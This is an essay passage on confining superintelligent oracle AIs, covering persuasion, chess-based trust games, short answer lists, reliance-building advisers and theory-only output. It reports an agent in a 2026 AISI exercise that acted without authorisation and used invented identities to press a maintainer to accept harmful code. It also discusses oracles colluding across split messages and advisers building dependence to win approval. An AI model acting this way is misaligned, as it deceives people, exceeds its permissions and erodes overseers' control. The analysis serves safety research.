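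A misaligned oracle might not need to change anyone's mind. In the persuasion experiments, the AI had to shift opinions that participants already held. A ministry that asks which vaccine design to use has no opinion to overcome and wants to follow the answer. Experiments that measure how far a system can move a reluctant reader are therefore weak evidence of how easily it could steer a willing one.

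In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a reader who was on guard. The agent was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

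SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how the agent nearly talked someone out of a correct conclusion. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had noticed the harmful code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts, both run by the agent, then argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter with a test that didn't depend on anyone's arguments. He ran the code on an isolated system, with another AI model to help him evaluate it, and found that he had been right.

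The agent had far more freedom than a confined oracle would have. AISI had given it open internet access and switched off its developer's cybersecurity filters, and in several runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that it could not finish the exercise by the intended route. AISI also could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It chose messages for their effect on a reader because it was trying to complete an assigned task, so a system can start treating its readers as a means to an end without having a grand or hostile aim. Anthropic later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

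AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but adds that in several cases they only narrowly succeeded. Demir could also read the code and run it in minutes, while a ministry that doubted a fifty-year plan for its hospitals would have no equivalent way to test it.

### Learning from chess when to trust an adviser

Readers might get better at handling untrustworthy advice if they could practise. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using chess, where machines already far outplay people. A player faces an opponent of equal strength and gets advice before each move from an oracle much stronger than either of them. The oracle is randomly assigned to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the assignment, and a hostile oracle is likely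 enough that ignoring every suggestion would be better than following them all.

The game tests whether the player can do better than by ignoring the oracle. Developers would first train artificial players and both kinds of oracle together over millions of games, then let people take the player's role. If trained players stopped listening whenever the chance of a friendly oracle fell below 40%, that would be a worse sign for superintelligent advisers than if they kept listening down to 20%. The researchers also wanted to vary message length, let players ask questions, and see whether players did best by following only the advice they could understand.

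The paper reports no such games, but it works through some simpler ones. Suppose a prize lies behind one of a hundred doors, only the oracle knows which, and the player may open one. A guess succeeds 1% of the time, so the player should open the door the oracle names if there is more than a 1% chance that the oracle is friendly. People with little to lose, such as a desperate chess player or a ministry that expects a catastrophe whatever it does on its own, are in much the same position. They have reason to follow an adviser even if they think it is probably hostile.

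In another game, the player opens two doors one after the other, with advice from an oracle before each. One door hides a prize worth 100, another hides a prize worth 10, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly oracle names the door with the larger prize first. A hostile oracle would never do so, because it would be giving away 100 for the chance to deny the player 10. So if the player finds the larger prize behind the first door, the oracle must be friendly, and the player can trust its advice about the second.

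If the game also has a trap that makes the player lose 1,000, but only if opened second, a hostile oracle can give away the great prize first, because a player who trusts it will then lose ten times as much. Both kinds of oracle now start with the same advice, so finding the prize doesn't help the player tell them apart. If there are very many doors, the player should follow the second piece of advice only when about 99% sure that the oracle is friendly. Good advice is evidence of good intentions only if giving it would defeat a hostile adviser's aims. A misaligned oracle that hoped to gain control of a country could cure a great many diseases first without giving up that goal.

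Miller and colleagues acknowledge that chess could not prepare anyone for a superintelligence able to override people's judgement altogether. They also worry that developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might think they could safely handle a superintelligent one.

In late 2023, members of an online forum began a set of informal games called *Deception Chess*, with people as the advisers. In the first game, the player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with the help of three advisers, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. Someone outside the game assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private. In a second game, the player had the same mix of advisers and faced a program rated 1400, roughly the level of a casual club player.

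One of the dishonest advisers said afterwards that at some point in the game the player had almost stopped trusting them. The same adviser had found it hard to retreat from a bad suggestion, because an honest expert would have known the others were lying and had no reason to give way. Having several advisers who could contradict one another seems to have constrained the dishonest ones. But a few games among volunteers cannot show how often a wary player will choose the right adviser. The dishonest advisers were also human, and a superintelligence might understand much better than they did which bad moves look good.

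### A fixed list of answers

The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' length-limited condition could still write a short paragraph, which is enough for an argument. A low-bandwidth oracle cannot argue. It can name one of the ministry's sixteen vaccine candidates, but it can't give a reason, add a warning or suggest a candidate that isn't on the list.

A short list reduces the number of answers a misaligned oracle can choose from. By the figures in the earlier table, a list of sixteen plans has about a 2% chance of containing an undetected disaster, compared with 74% for a list of a thousand. The ministry can also spend far more time examining each plan. Both benefits hold whatever the oracle wants. But if one of the sixteen has a flaw that nobody has noticed, a misaligned oracle can still pick it every time.

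Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest two ways to write the list of permitted answers. People can check every answer on it, or they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous and permit anything shorter. The second method is weaker because nobody knows that length and it depends on the question. A "yes" is harmless in reply to most questions, but not if the question is whether to launch a missile.

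The design also needs a reward that covers one question only. Suppose an investor asks which company on a stock exchange will do best next week. If the list L contains |L| companies and the one the oracle names, *o*, finishes in position *r*(*o*), the reward is

R(*o*) = (|L| − *r*(*o*)) / (|L| − 1).

The oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best company and 0 for naming the worst. With sixteen companies, it gets 12/15, or 0.8, for naming the fourth best. After a week the investor gives the reward and the episode ends, so an oracle whose only goal is this reward gains nothing by preparing for later questions.

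Some answers are harder to score. If a ministry asks an oracle which of sixteen research projects to fund and then funds only that one, it never learns how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The ministry can judge "better" however it likes, since a capable oracle can work out what its judges will approve of. The oracle then has an incentive to please the judges, which amounts to giving good advice only if they judge well.

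People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers before the outcome is known, so those answers can bring about what they predict, unlike the scored answers of a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it. For example, the vaccine that works best in a trial will usually be the same whether or not the oracle has named it.

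A greater drawback is that people have to think of the answers themselves. An oracle that chooses from a list of sixteen candidate vaccines can save a ministry years of trials if one of them works, but it cannot invent another if none do.

### How short answers add up

Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs a ten-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. People have checked all 32 answers that each oracle can give, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages that the two answers can form together.

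Medicine has a similar problem. Suppose a doctor can prescribe one of 32 heart drugs along with one of 32 drugs for an infection. Testing each drug alone takes 64 tests, but there are 1,024 pairs, and some may be dangerous even if every drug is safe by itself.

Two oracles that both wanted to escape could each supply a harmless half of a dangerous message without exceeding the length limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that people can avoid this if they check and reward the first oracle's answer, then shut that oracle down before starting the next. This works only if the first answer can be checked without the second, as when someone asks for the region where an outbreak began and then for the town.

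One oracle that answers many questions can do the same if it cares about what happens after the current one. Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so ten answers select among 1,024 sequences, twenty among about a million, and thirty among

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

Someone who read one possible sequence of thirty yes-or-no answers every second, day and night, would need 34 years to read them all. Yet each sequence carries only thirty bits, about as much information as an English phrase of five or six words. This comparison uses a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English text carries roughly one bit per letter.

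Thirty bits, or thirty yes-or-no answers, can still matter a great deal because the questions supply most of the meaning. A user could in theory extract a computer program by asking whether its first binary digit is a 1, then its second, and so on, but a program of 10,000 digits would take 10,000 questions, and a simple rule could forbid such questions. More realistically, a ministry might settle thirty choices about its hospitals by asking the AI yes-or-no questions, and end up with one of about a billion possible health systems. Officials may have considered each choice carefully, but they will have examined almost none of the combinations, and each answer influences which question they ask next.

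An oracle's operators can limit its influence by checking its answers. If they can verify 27 of 30 yes-or-no answers, a misaligned oracle trying to avoid detection can freely choose only the other three, which are enough to select among eight outcomes. Erasing the oracle's memory between questions would also make it harder for the oracle to carry out a plan that needs several answers.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that an oracle allowed to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" could still steer research, even by repeating "undetermined". If scientists ask whether each of twenty approaches to a disease will work and hear "undetermined" about five of them, they will probably move their money to the others. The oracle could choose those five to keep people from pursuing them. Scientists could hardly ever prove the answer wrong, since it makes no claim about the disease.

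Developers could discourage an oracle from saying "undetermined" when it knows the answer by scoring its responses. If a correct "yes" or "no" earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "undetermined" earns 0.8, an oracle that wants the highest score will say "undetermined" only when it is less than 80% sure. An oracle with other aims could accept the lower score. People could mix in questions they have already settled to see whether it withholds answers it should know, though it might recognise those questions and answer them properly.

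### Comparing several oracles

Because any one oracle might be misaligned, people could put the same question to several and act only when they agree. Suppose there are three oracles, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all three are misaligned is then one in a thousand, and in every other case at least one aligned oracle could contradict a false answer.

However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. Developers would probably train all three oracles on similar data by similar methods, so a mistake that misaligned one could misalign the others. If they always failed together, the risk would still be 10%, the same as with one oracle. Keeping them in separate boxes would stop them from exchanging messages, but oracles with the same aim might still reach the same false answer by each working out what the others would say. Using systems from rival companies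 would help, though rivals copy each other's methods.

Comparing answers is also most useful when a question has one correct answer, which is when people tend to need the comparison least. Ten honest oracles would all agree on the factors of a number, but they would probably produce ten different plans for reorganising a country's hospitals, and the ministry could not tell from the disagreement whether any of them was misaligned.

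## Reliance on the adviser that grows with use

People may lose control over a long series of answers even if they can refuse each one. Checking advice takes effort, and people who keep getting good answers tend to stop checking. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can no longer find the way alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and is free to ignore any instruction, but rarely ignores one.

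Reliance is the share of a person's decisions that follow the adviser without independent judgement. Premise 3 of the case for confinement is that people can recognise and refuse harmful answers, but this ability protects them only while they still use it. If an adviser's answers can increase reliance, a system that was harmless at first may become dangerous without any change in its aims or confinement. The opinion shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months, but reliance can grow with each use.

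### A model of growing reliance

Oberman divides the relationship into rounds, each with one message from the adviser and one decision by the person. With probability ε the person does what the message recommends, and with probability 1 − ε they do what they would have done without it, so ε is the person's reliance. In the next round it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is the share of reliance that fades each round and η measures how strongly the latest message builds it. The factor 1 − ε is the independence the person has left, so each message adds less than the one before. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, somebody who starts with no reliance reaches 10% after one round and 18.5% after two, and eventually levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds. If reliance never fades, it climbs towards 100%.

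The value of η depends on the message. A complete, plain answer might have an η of zero, while flattery, or advice that leaves the person needing to come back, might have a high one. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, so someone who examined each recommendation for harm would find nothing wrong.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser recommends. In his simplest example, the person chooses each round between a difficult task they value and an easy one they don't. Without the adviser, they would always choose the difficult task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, they do the difficult task in only 1 − ε of the rounds, where ε is their reliance on the adviser. At 50% reliance, they can guarantee themselves only half of what they would have achieved alone.

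### Why a longer relationship favours building reliance

Suppose developers reward the adviser in each round according to the user's approval, and the adviser chooses between two kinds of message. The most helpful answer earns *q* + αε, while a slightly less useful message that builds reliance earns *q* − *c* + αε. Here *q* is the approval for the best possible answer, *c* is the approval lost by being less useful, and α measures how much extra approval comes from reliance. Reliance raises approval because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less.

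Building reliance therefore loses the adviser some approval now and gains it a little in every later round. Whether the gains outweigh the loss depends on how many later rounds there are and on γ, the weight that the adviser gives to approval one round later compared with approval now.

Oberman works through a case with α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, in which reliance starts at zero and does not fade during a session. Building reliance in the first round costs 0.1 and raises approval by 0.01 in every round after it. A session of 15 rounds has 14 later rounds, so the total return is

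0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097,

which is less than the cost. A sixteenth round brings the return to 0.102, which is more. The adviser that earns the most approval therefore never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

In a session of 16 rounds it does so only once, and reliance rises to just 1%. The incentive begins at the switch, long before the loss becomes serious. The table extends the calculation to longer sessions.

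| Rounds in the session | Rounds spent building reliance | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The adviser stops at 47% because each further message would add too little reliance to be worth sending. A more patient adviser, with γ at 0.99 and no limit on the session, would continue until reliance reached about 90%. An adviser with γ below *c*/(αη + *c*), which is 0.909 here, would never start, however long the session lasted.

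This adviser only has to maximise approval over many rounds, with no hostile aim and no interest in what the person does. A trained system might not learn to do that, since Krueger and colleagues trained small models in the ordinary way and found that they ignored how their guesses affected later rounds.

### Checks, caps and resets

A developer testing an adviser before release might find that people ignore nearly all its advice, so no answer could do much harm at that point. The possible harm grows as people come to rely on the adviser. Oberman considers a rule that no message may shift a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes, because a person who follows 5% of the advice can change at most 5% of their behaviour by following it, and the limit rises with their reliance. He proves that a check of this kind cannot guarantee any limit on the eventual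 loss below total loss if it ignores how long the relationship will last.

A cap works better because it keeps reliance below a fixed level through a rule or mechanism that nothing said in the conversation can change. For example, a ministry might require officials to decide nine in ten cases before they see the adviser's answer. In the two-task example, a 10% cap ensures that the person can still do the task they value at least 90% of the time.

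The general guarantee is much weaker. Oberman shows that a cap of *k* limits the loss to *k*/(1 − γ)², while the largest possible loss is 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.95, the largest possible loss is 20. A cap of 1% limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 5% or more guarantees nothing. Mistakes can add up over many rounds, and one bad decision can spoil every round that follows. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and an adviser may still gain by building reliance up to the limit.

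A third safeguard is to reset reliance to zero at regular intervals. If the resets come often enough, the adviser never gains enough from building reliance to make it worthwhile, so the incentive disappears. In Oberman's example, a reset every 15 rounds is enough. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper had already included a suggestion of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord. Oberman adds a formula for how long a session can last before the incentive appears.

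Reliance depends on the person's habits as well as the conversation. Developers can erase an adviser's memory overnight, but an official who trusted it yesterday will probably still trust it today. A full reset might require new staff or a long period of work without the adviser. Oberman's model allows for users who start each session with some trust, in which case resets do not limit the adviser's influence. Resets also do not limit an adviser that builds reliance very quickly. If each message removed 20% of the person's remaining independence, reliance could reach 96% by the last of 15 rounds.

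None of these safeguards undoes what people have already done on the adviser's recommendation. Suppose an adviser recommends in every round that a country permanently close its only vaccine factory, and a strict cap limits the chance that officials follow the advice to 1% each time. The chance that the factory is still open is 37% after a hundred rounds and 5% after three hundred. A low cap protects people much better in everyday choices than in decisions they cannot reverse.

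### What the model leaves out

The people in Oberman's model either follow a message or do what they would have done without it. Real people also use advice to make their own plans. A driver told to take an unexpected turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who reason this way can benefit from advice and still make the decision themselves, though an adviser that predicted their reasoning could influence them this way too. Oberman leaves open whether relying more on the adviser always reduces what people can guarantee for themselves.

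In the model, reliance also grows whether or not the advice is good. This suits a worst-case analysis, but people who lose money on a recommendation often become more careful. The model would be more realistic if bad results reduced reliance, although this would not protect against harm that nobody traced to the advice.

The incentive to build reliance depends entirely on the assumption that reliant people give more approval. If α is zero, the adviser gains nothing from reliance. The effect of resets depends just as much on *c*, the approval the adviser loses by sending messages that build reliance. If *c* is zero, these messages increase its total approval in any session of more than one round, and a reset every 15 rounds no longer removes the incentive.

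There is some evidence that users don't mark down answers that might increase their reliance on the adviser. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to compare answers that decided a personal question for them with answers that helped them think. People preferred the answers that decided for them overall, but chose the others when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. Neither study measured whether the preferred answers made people more reliant later, so this is only indirect evidence about *c*.

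### How people use today's advisers

Sharma and colleagues used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

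Some of these conversations resemble the driver's gradual loss of independence. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, accepted the AI's words with little or no change, and immediately asked for the next message. In 0.018% of all conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over a message they had sent. This is probably an underestimate, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the AI.

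Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have come to trust the AI more, or different people may have started sending feedback.

Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. Cheng and colleagues did this with 140,834 messages that 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, the share that asked the AI to interpret, judge, decide or write something for the user rose steadily; its correlation with time was 0.80. That figure measures how steady the rise was, not how large. The paper uses "oracle" to mean an authority that people consult about their own lives, rather than a confined system.

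Only 12 of the 52 users correctly named the role they gave the AI most often, and the group tended to underestimate how much they asked it to decide for them. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 said they used it about the right amount. The group was small and chosen because its members already discussed personal matters with AI, but their mistakes matter for the freedom to ignore advice, because people are unlikely to correct a habit they don't know they have.

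Cheng and colleagues tested whether people hand over more to an AI than to a person. In their experiment, 520 participants discussed a decision they were unsure about with a language model, which they believed was either an AI or another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI asked it to interpret, judge, decide or write for them in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a person. Part of the gap may come from the models' style, since they imitated a person when participants believed they were talking to one. If the rest comes from what people expect of AI, they already rely on it somewhat in their first conversation, and erasing the AI's memory would not remove that reliance.

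The team also looked at whether an AI's behaviour changes how much people hand over to it, as Oberman assumes it does. They analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people used an AI that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Requests that handed something over to the AI made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. These requests increased significantly over the three weeks with the agreeable AI, but not with the balanced one. The differences are small, and the challenging AI had as large an average effect as the agreeable one.

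None of these studies measures ε itself, since a person may ask an AI whether to quit a job and then ignore the reply. The studies make it plausible that people hand over more of their judgement over time, but they cannot show how much of the increase comes from the advisers' behaviour and how much from better answers.

### Whether people lose the skills they stop using

Oberman assumes that people's unaided ability stays the same, so someone who stops relying on the adviser can decide as well as before. If their skills fade, a reset returns the decision to people who can no longer make it well.

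Colonoscopy offers one of the few direct tests of reliance on an adviser. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

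Doctors at the centres still used the AI for some examinations but not for others, and their results without it got worse. Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that 19 doctors may not be typical. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in this way.

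Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

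The Norwegian trial is the better test of what happens when people lose access to an adviser. For experienced doctors, its results are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The trial provides weaker evidence about the less experienced doctors, because some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the loss of skill and that there is no established remedy.

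The doctors in both studies had learned to examine patients without AI and used it for months rather than decades. Officials who had planned hospitals only with a superintelligence's help would have no earlier skill to return to.

### Loss of influence across a society

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even if each person's reliance does little harm, the combined effect may be serious. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI becomes better than people at more and more of the work that keeps the economy and culture going, and competition pushes people out of those roles. People influence the economy and culture partly because their work is needed. For example, a firm that cannot run without its workers has to take some notice of what they want. As that need disappears, people lose their influence without anyone deciding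 to give it up.

An AI confined to advice cannot fill anybody's post, which seems to prevent this, but Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. An official who signs whatever the adviser drafts still holds the post, but the ministry's decisions may no longer reflect what that official or anybody else in the country values. Competition could spread this practice, just as it spreads profitable advice among firms, even with a person still in every position of power.

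A cap on reliance is hard to maintain in these conditions. Oberman points out that the people in any institution that enforces a cap use the adviser themselves. His guarantees also cover only one person's relationship with one adviser. But the argument about society is still a forecast, and studies of individual users do not test it. Voters and regulators might notice the change early enough to respond, especially if some of them had not come to rely on the adviser.

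### When reliance is reasonable

Relying on an adviser that is usually right can be rational. If an official working alone chooses the right policy 90% of the time and the adviser 98% of the time, an official who always follows the adviser makes a fifth as many mistakes. Overruling the adviser makes sense only when the official has information it lacks. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and that somebody with satellite navigation loses no power by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Similarly, a colonoscopy patient could reasonably prefer an examination with AI even if AI made doctors somewhat worse at working alone. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

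Following the same adviser can be rational for each person but dangerous for everyone together. Suppose forty health ministries face the same outbreak, and each has an independent 10% chance of choosing a disastrous policy if it decides alone. On average, four will fail, and the others can send help. If all forty follow one adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, the average number of failures falls to 0.8, but there is a 2% chance that every country fails at once. Each ministry has reduced its own risk, but whether the world is safer depends on whether it could recover from forty simultaneous failures.

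The 98% figure also comes from past answers, and a misaligned adviser could earn it by answering well until a wrong answer served its aims. Oberman considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. That person loses nothing, but at 47% reliance they could lose almost half of what they value if the recommendations changed. Patients face a similar risk with doctors, but they have reasons to trust them besides a good record, including medical training, ethical rules and the chance of an independent second opinion. Heavy reliance on a superintelligence would be reasonable if people had comparably good evidence about its aims, but confinement was meant to make such evidence unnecessary.

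## Output restricted to theory, narrow subjects and checkable proofs

People can check a mathematical proof, unlike a fifty-year plan for hospitals, without trusting its author. The strictest confinement proposals therefore let a superintelligence publish only theory, in the hope that its aims will matter less.

Three different restrictions go by this name. One limits the subject, for example to mathematics and physics. Another lets the system state what is true but not recommend anything. A third allows a result to be released only if a small trusted program has checked it. A system can satisfy one restriction and break the others. The statement "This virus spreads through drinking water" recommends nothing, but it is not mathematics or physics, and no program could confirm it by logic alone.

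### An oracle for one subject

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that an oracle would pose less risk if it were very good at solving the Navier–Stokes equations and good at little else. These equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Such an oracle might help engineers improve a wing, but it would have no information about them, so it could hardly choose answers to manipulate them.

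In September 2026 an AI system settled the famous question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, said the problem had "apparently been settled".

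The system that worked on this proof was broader than the narrow oracle of the 2012 paper. It consisted of about 10,000 agents, all running the same unreleased model. The agents read a stored copy of the internet, ran code and sent one another 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. The model is probably general-purpose, though outsiders cannot confirm this until OpenAI releases it. OpenAI did not call it general-purpose in its announcement, but said that it had performed better than any predecessor on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics". On social media, OpenAI described it as a "next-generation model" that had improved sharply on many benchmarks.

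Narrow systems have also done well at mathematics. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, one of them built specifically for geometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, reaching silver-medal standard. A year later OpenAI's experimental language model solved five. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes the company's researchers as crediting general-purpose methods, with very little competition-specific training. If general systems are usually the best at mathematics, people who insist on a narrow one will have to accept weaker results.

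Developers can still tell a general system to publish only mathematics, but this gives much less protection than the narrow oracle would. The system still knows about its readers and may still prefer some futures to others. The restriction only reduces the ways it can act on that knowledge.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results in fields from number theory to statistical physics. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

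OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat this claim as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. His doubt concerns how the model found the proofs. Readers don't need the model to check whether the proofs are correct.

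Some of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard put the share at around 45% in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code does not always cover a paper's main claim. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 without restrictions, but its code proves only a corollary. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a formal version at about 42%. By any of these counts, more than half of the collection had only a written argument to support it.

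Reviewers soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others to repair proofs or clarify conditions. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. An outside group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group had not endorsed the findings. In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to interpret the Lean code.

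Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, mostly because people had checked so little. At one month per manuscript, a referee would need sixty years to check them all. Restricting an oracle to mathematics therefore doesn't ensure that people will check what it publishes, even though they can inspect every step.

### Statements that recommend nothing

A system can easily obey a ban on recommendations and still lead readers to the same action. "Order vaccine 7" is a recommendation, while "of these sixteen vaccines, vaccine 7 prevents the most deaths per dose" is a statement of fact. A ministry that wants to prevent deaths will order vaccine 7 after reading either sentence, because it already has the goal and needs only the fact. One benefit of the ban is that the factual sentence names the standard of comparison, so an official who also cares about cost can see that the comparison leaves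 cost out.

The history of the nuclear chain reaction shows how much readers can do with a theory. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee living in London, realised that neutrons could enter an atomic nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the two would produce four, the four would produce eight, and eighty doublings would produce

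2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Each step would release energy, and the steps would follow one another within a tiny fraction of a second.

Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Within months, experiments in New York and Paris showed that the split released more than one neutron on average. Szilard asked other physicists to keep this secret, but the Paris group published its results.

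In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the element, might be enough for a bomb. A bare sphere needs about fifty kilograms, but their estimate helped persuade the British government that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent about two billion dollars on the project, which employed some 130,000 people at its height, and dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Szilard had organised a petition in July asking President Truman not to use the weapon before offering Japan public terms of surrender, but it had no effect.

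Szilard's idea and the neutron measurements were information hazards even though they contained no advice to build anything, because governments at war could see how to use them and the physicists who found them could not take them back. Frisch and Peierls's estimate also shows that a theoretical result can prompt a government to act even if it is wrong by a factor of fifty.

However, nearly twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the bomb. For more than five of them, nobody knew which element to use, and an oracle restricted to physics might have supplied that answer in an afternoon. It could not have built the factories that separated uranium-235, which took years even with the resources of a large country. When a project needs factories like these, governments have a chance to notice it and intervene. Theory is more dangerous when people can apply it without building anything.

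Some mathematical proofs could help people do harm. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. If an oracle proved that one of these problems was easy, the proof would probably contain a fast method of solving it, and anyone who programmed the method could read other people's encrypted messages.

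Some results about computing have less direct uses. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logical problem. Researchers had relied on it to argue that many other tasks have no fast solution. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* explains that losing the assumption does not by itself provide faster algorithms for those tasks. People would still have to find them, though the oracle could help.

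### Theory about AI itself

Machine learning is probably where theory reaches practice fastest. In June 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, a neural network design whose central operation fits on one line of algebra. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design. The transformer was an invention tested by experiment rather than a theorem, but an oracle could supply the same kind of formula as a purely mathematical result, and the laboratory that asked for it would already own the computers needed to try it.

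By 2026 AI systems were also doing some of the work between the formula and the trained model. OpenAI's agents, for example, could finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Such agents could write the code for a new training method and run the first tests with little human help, which would leave fewer people who could notice a problem.

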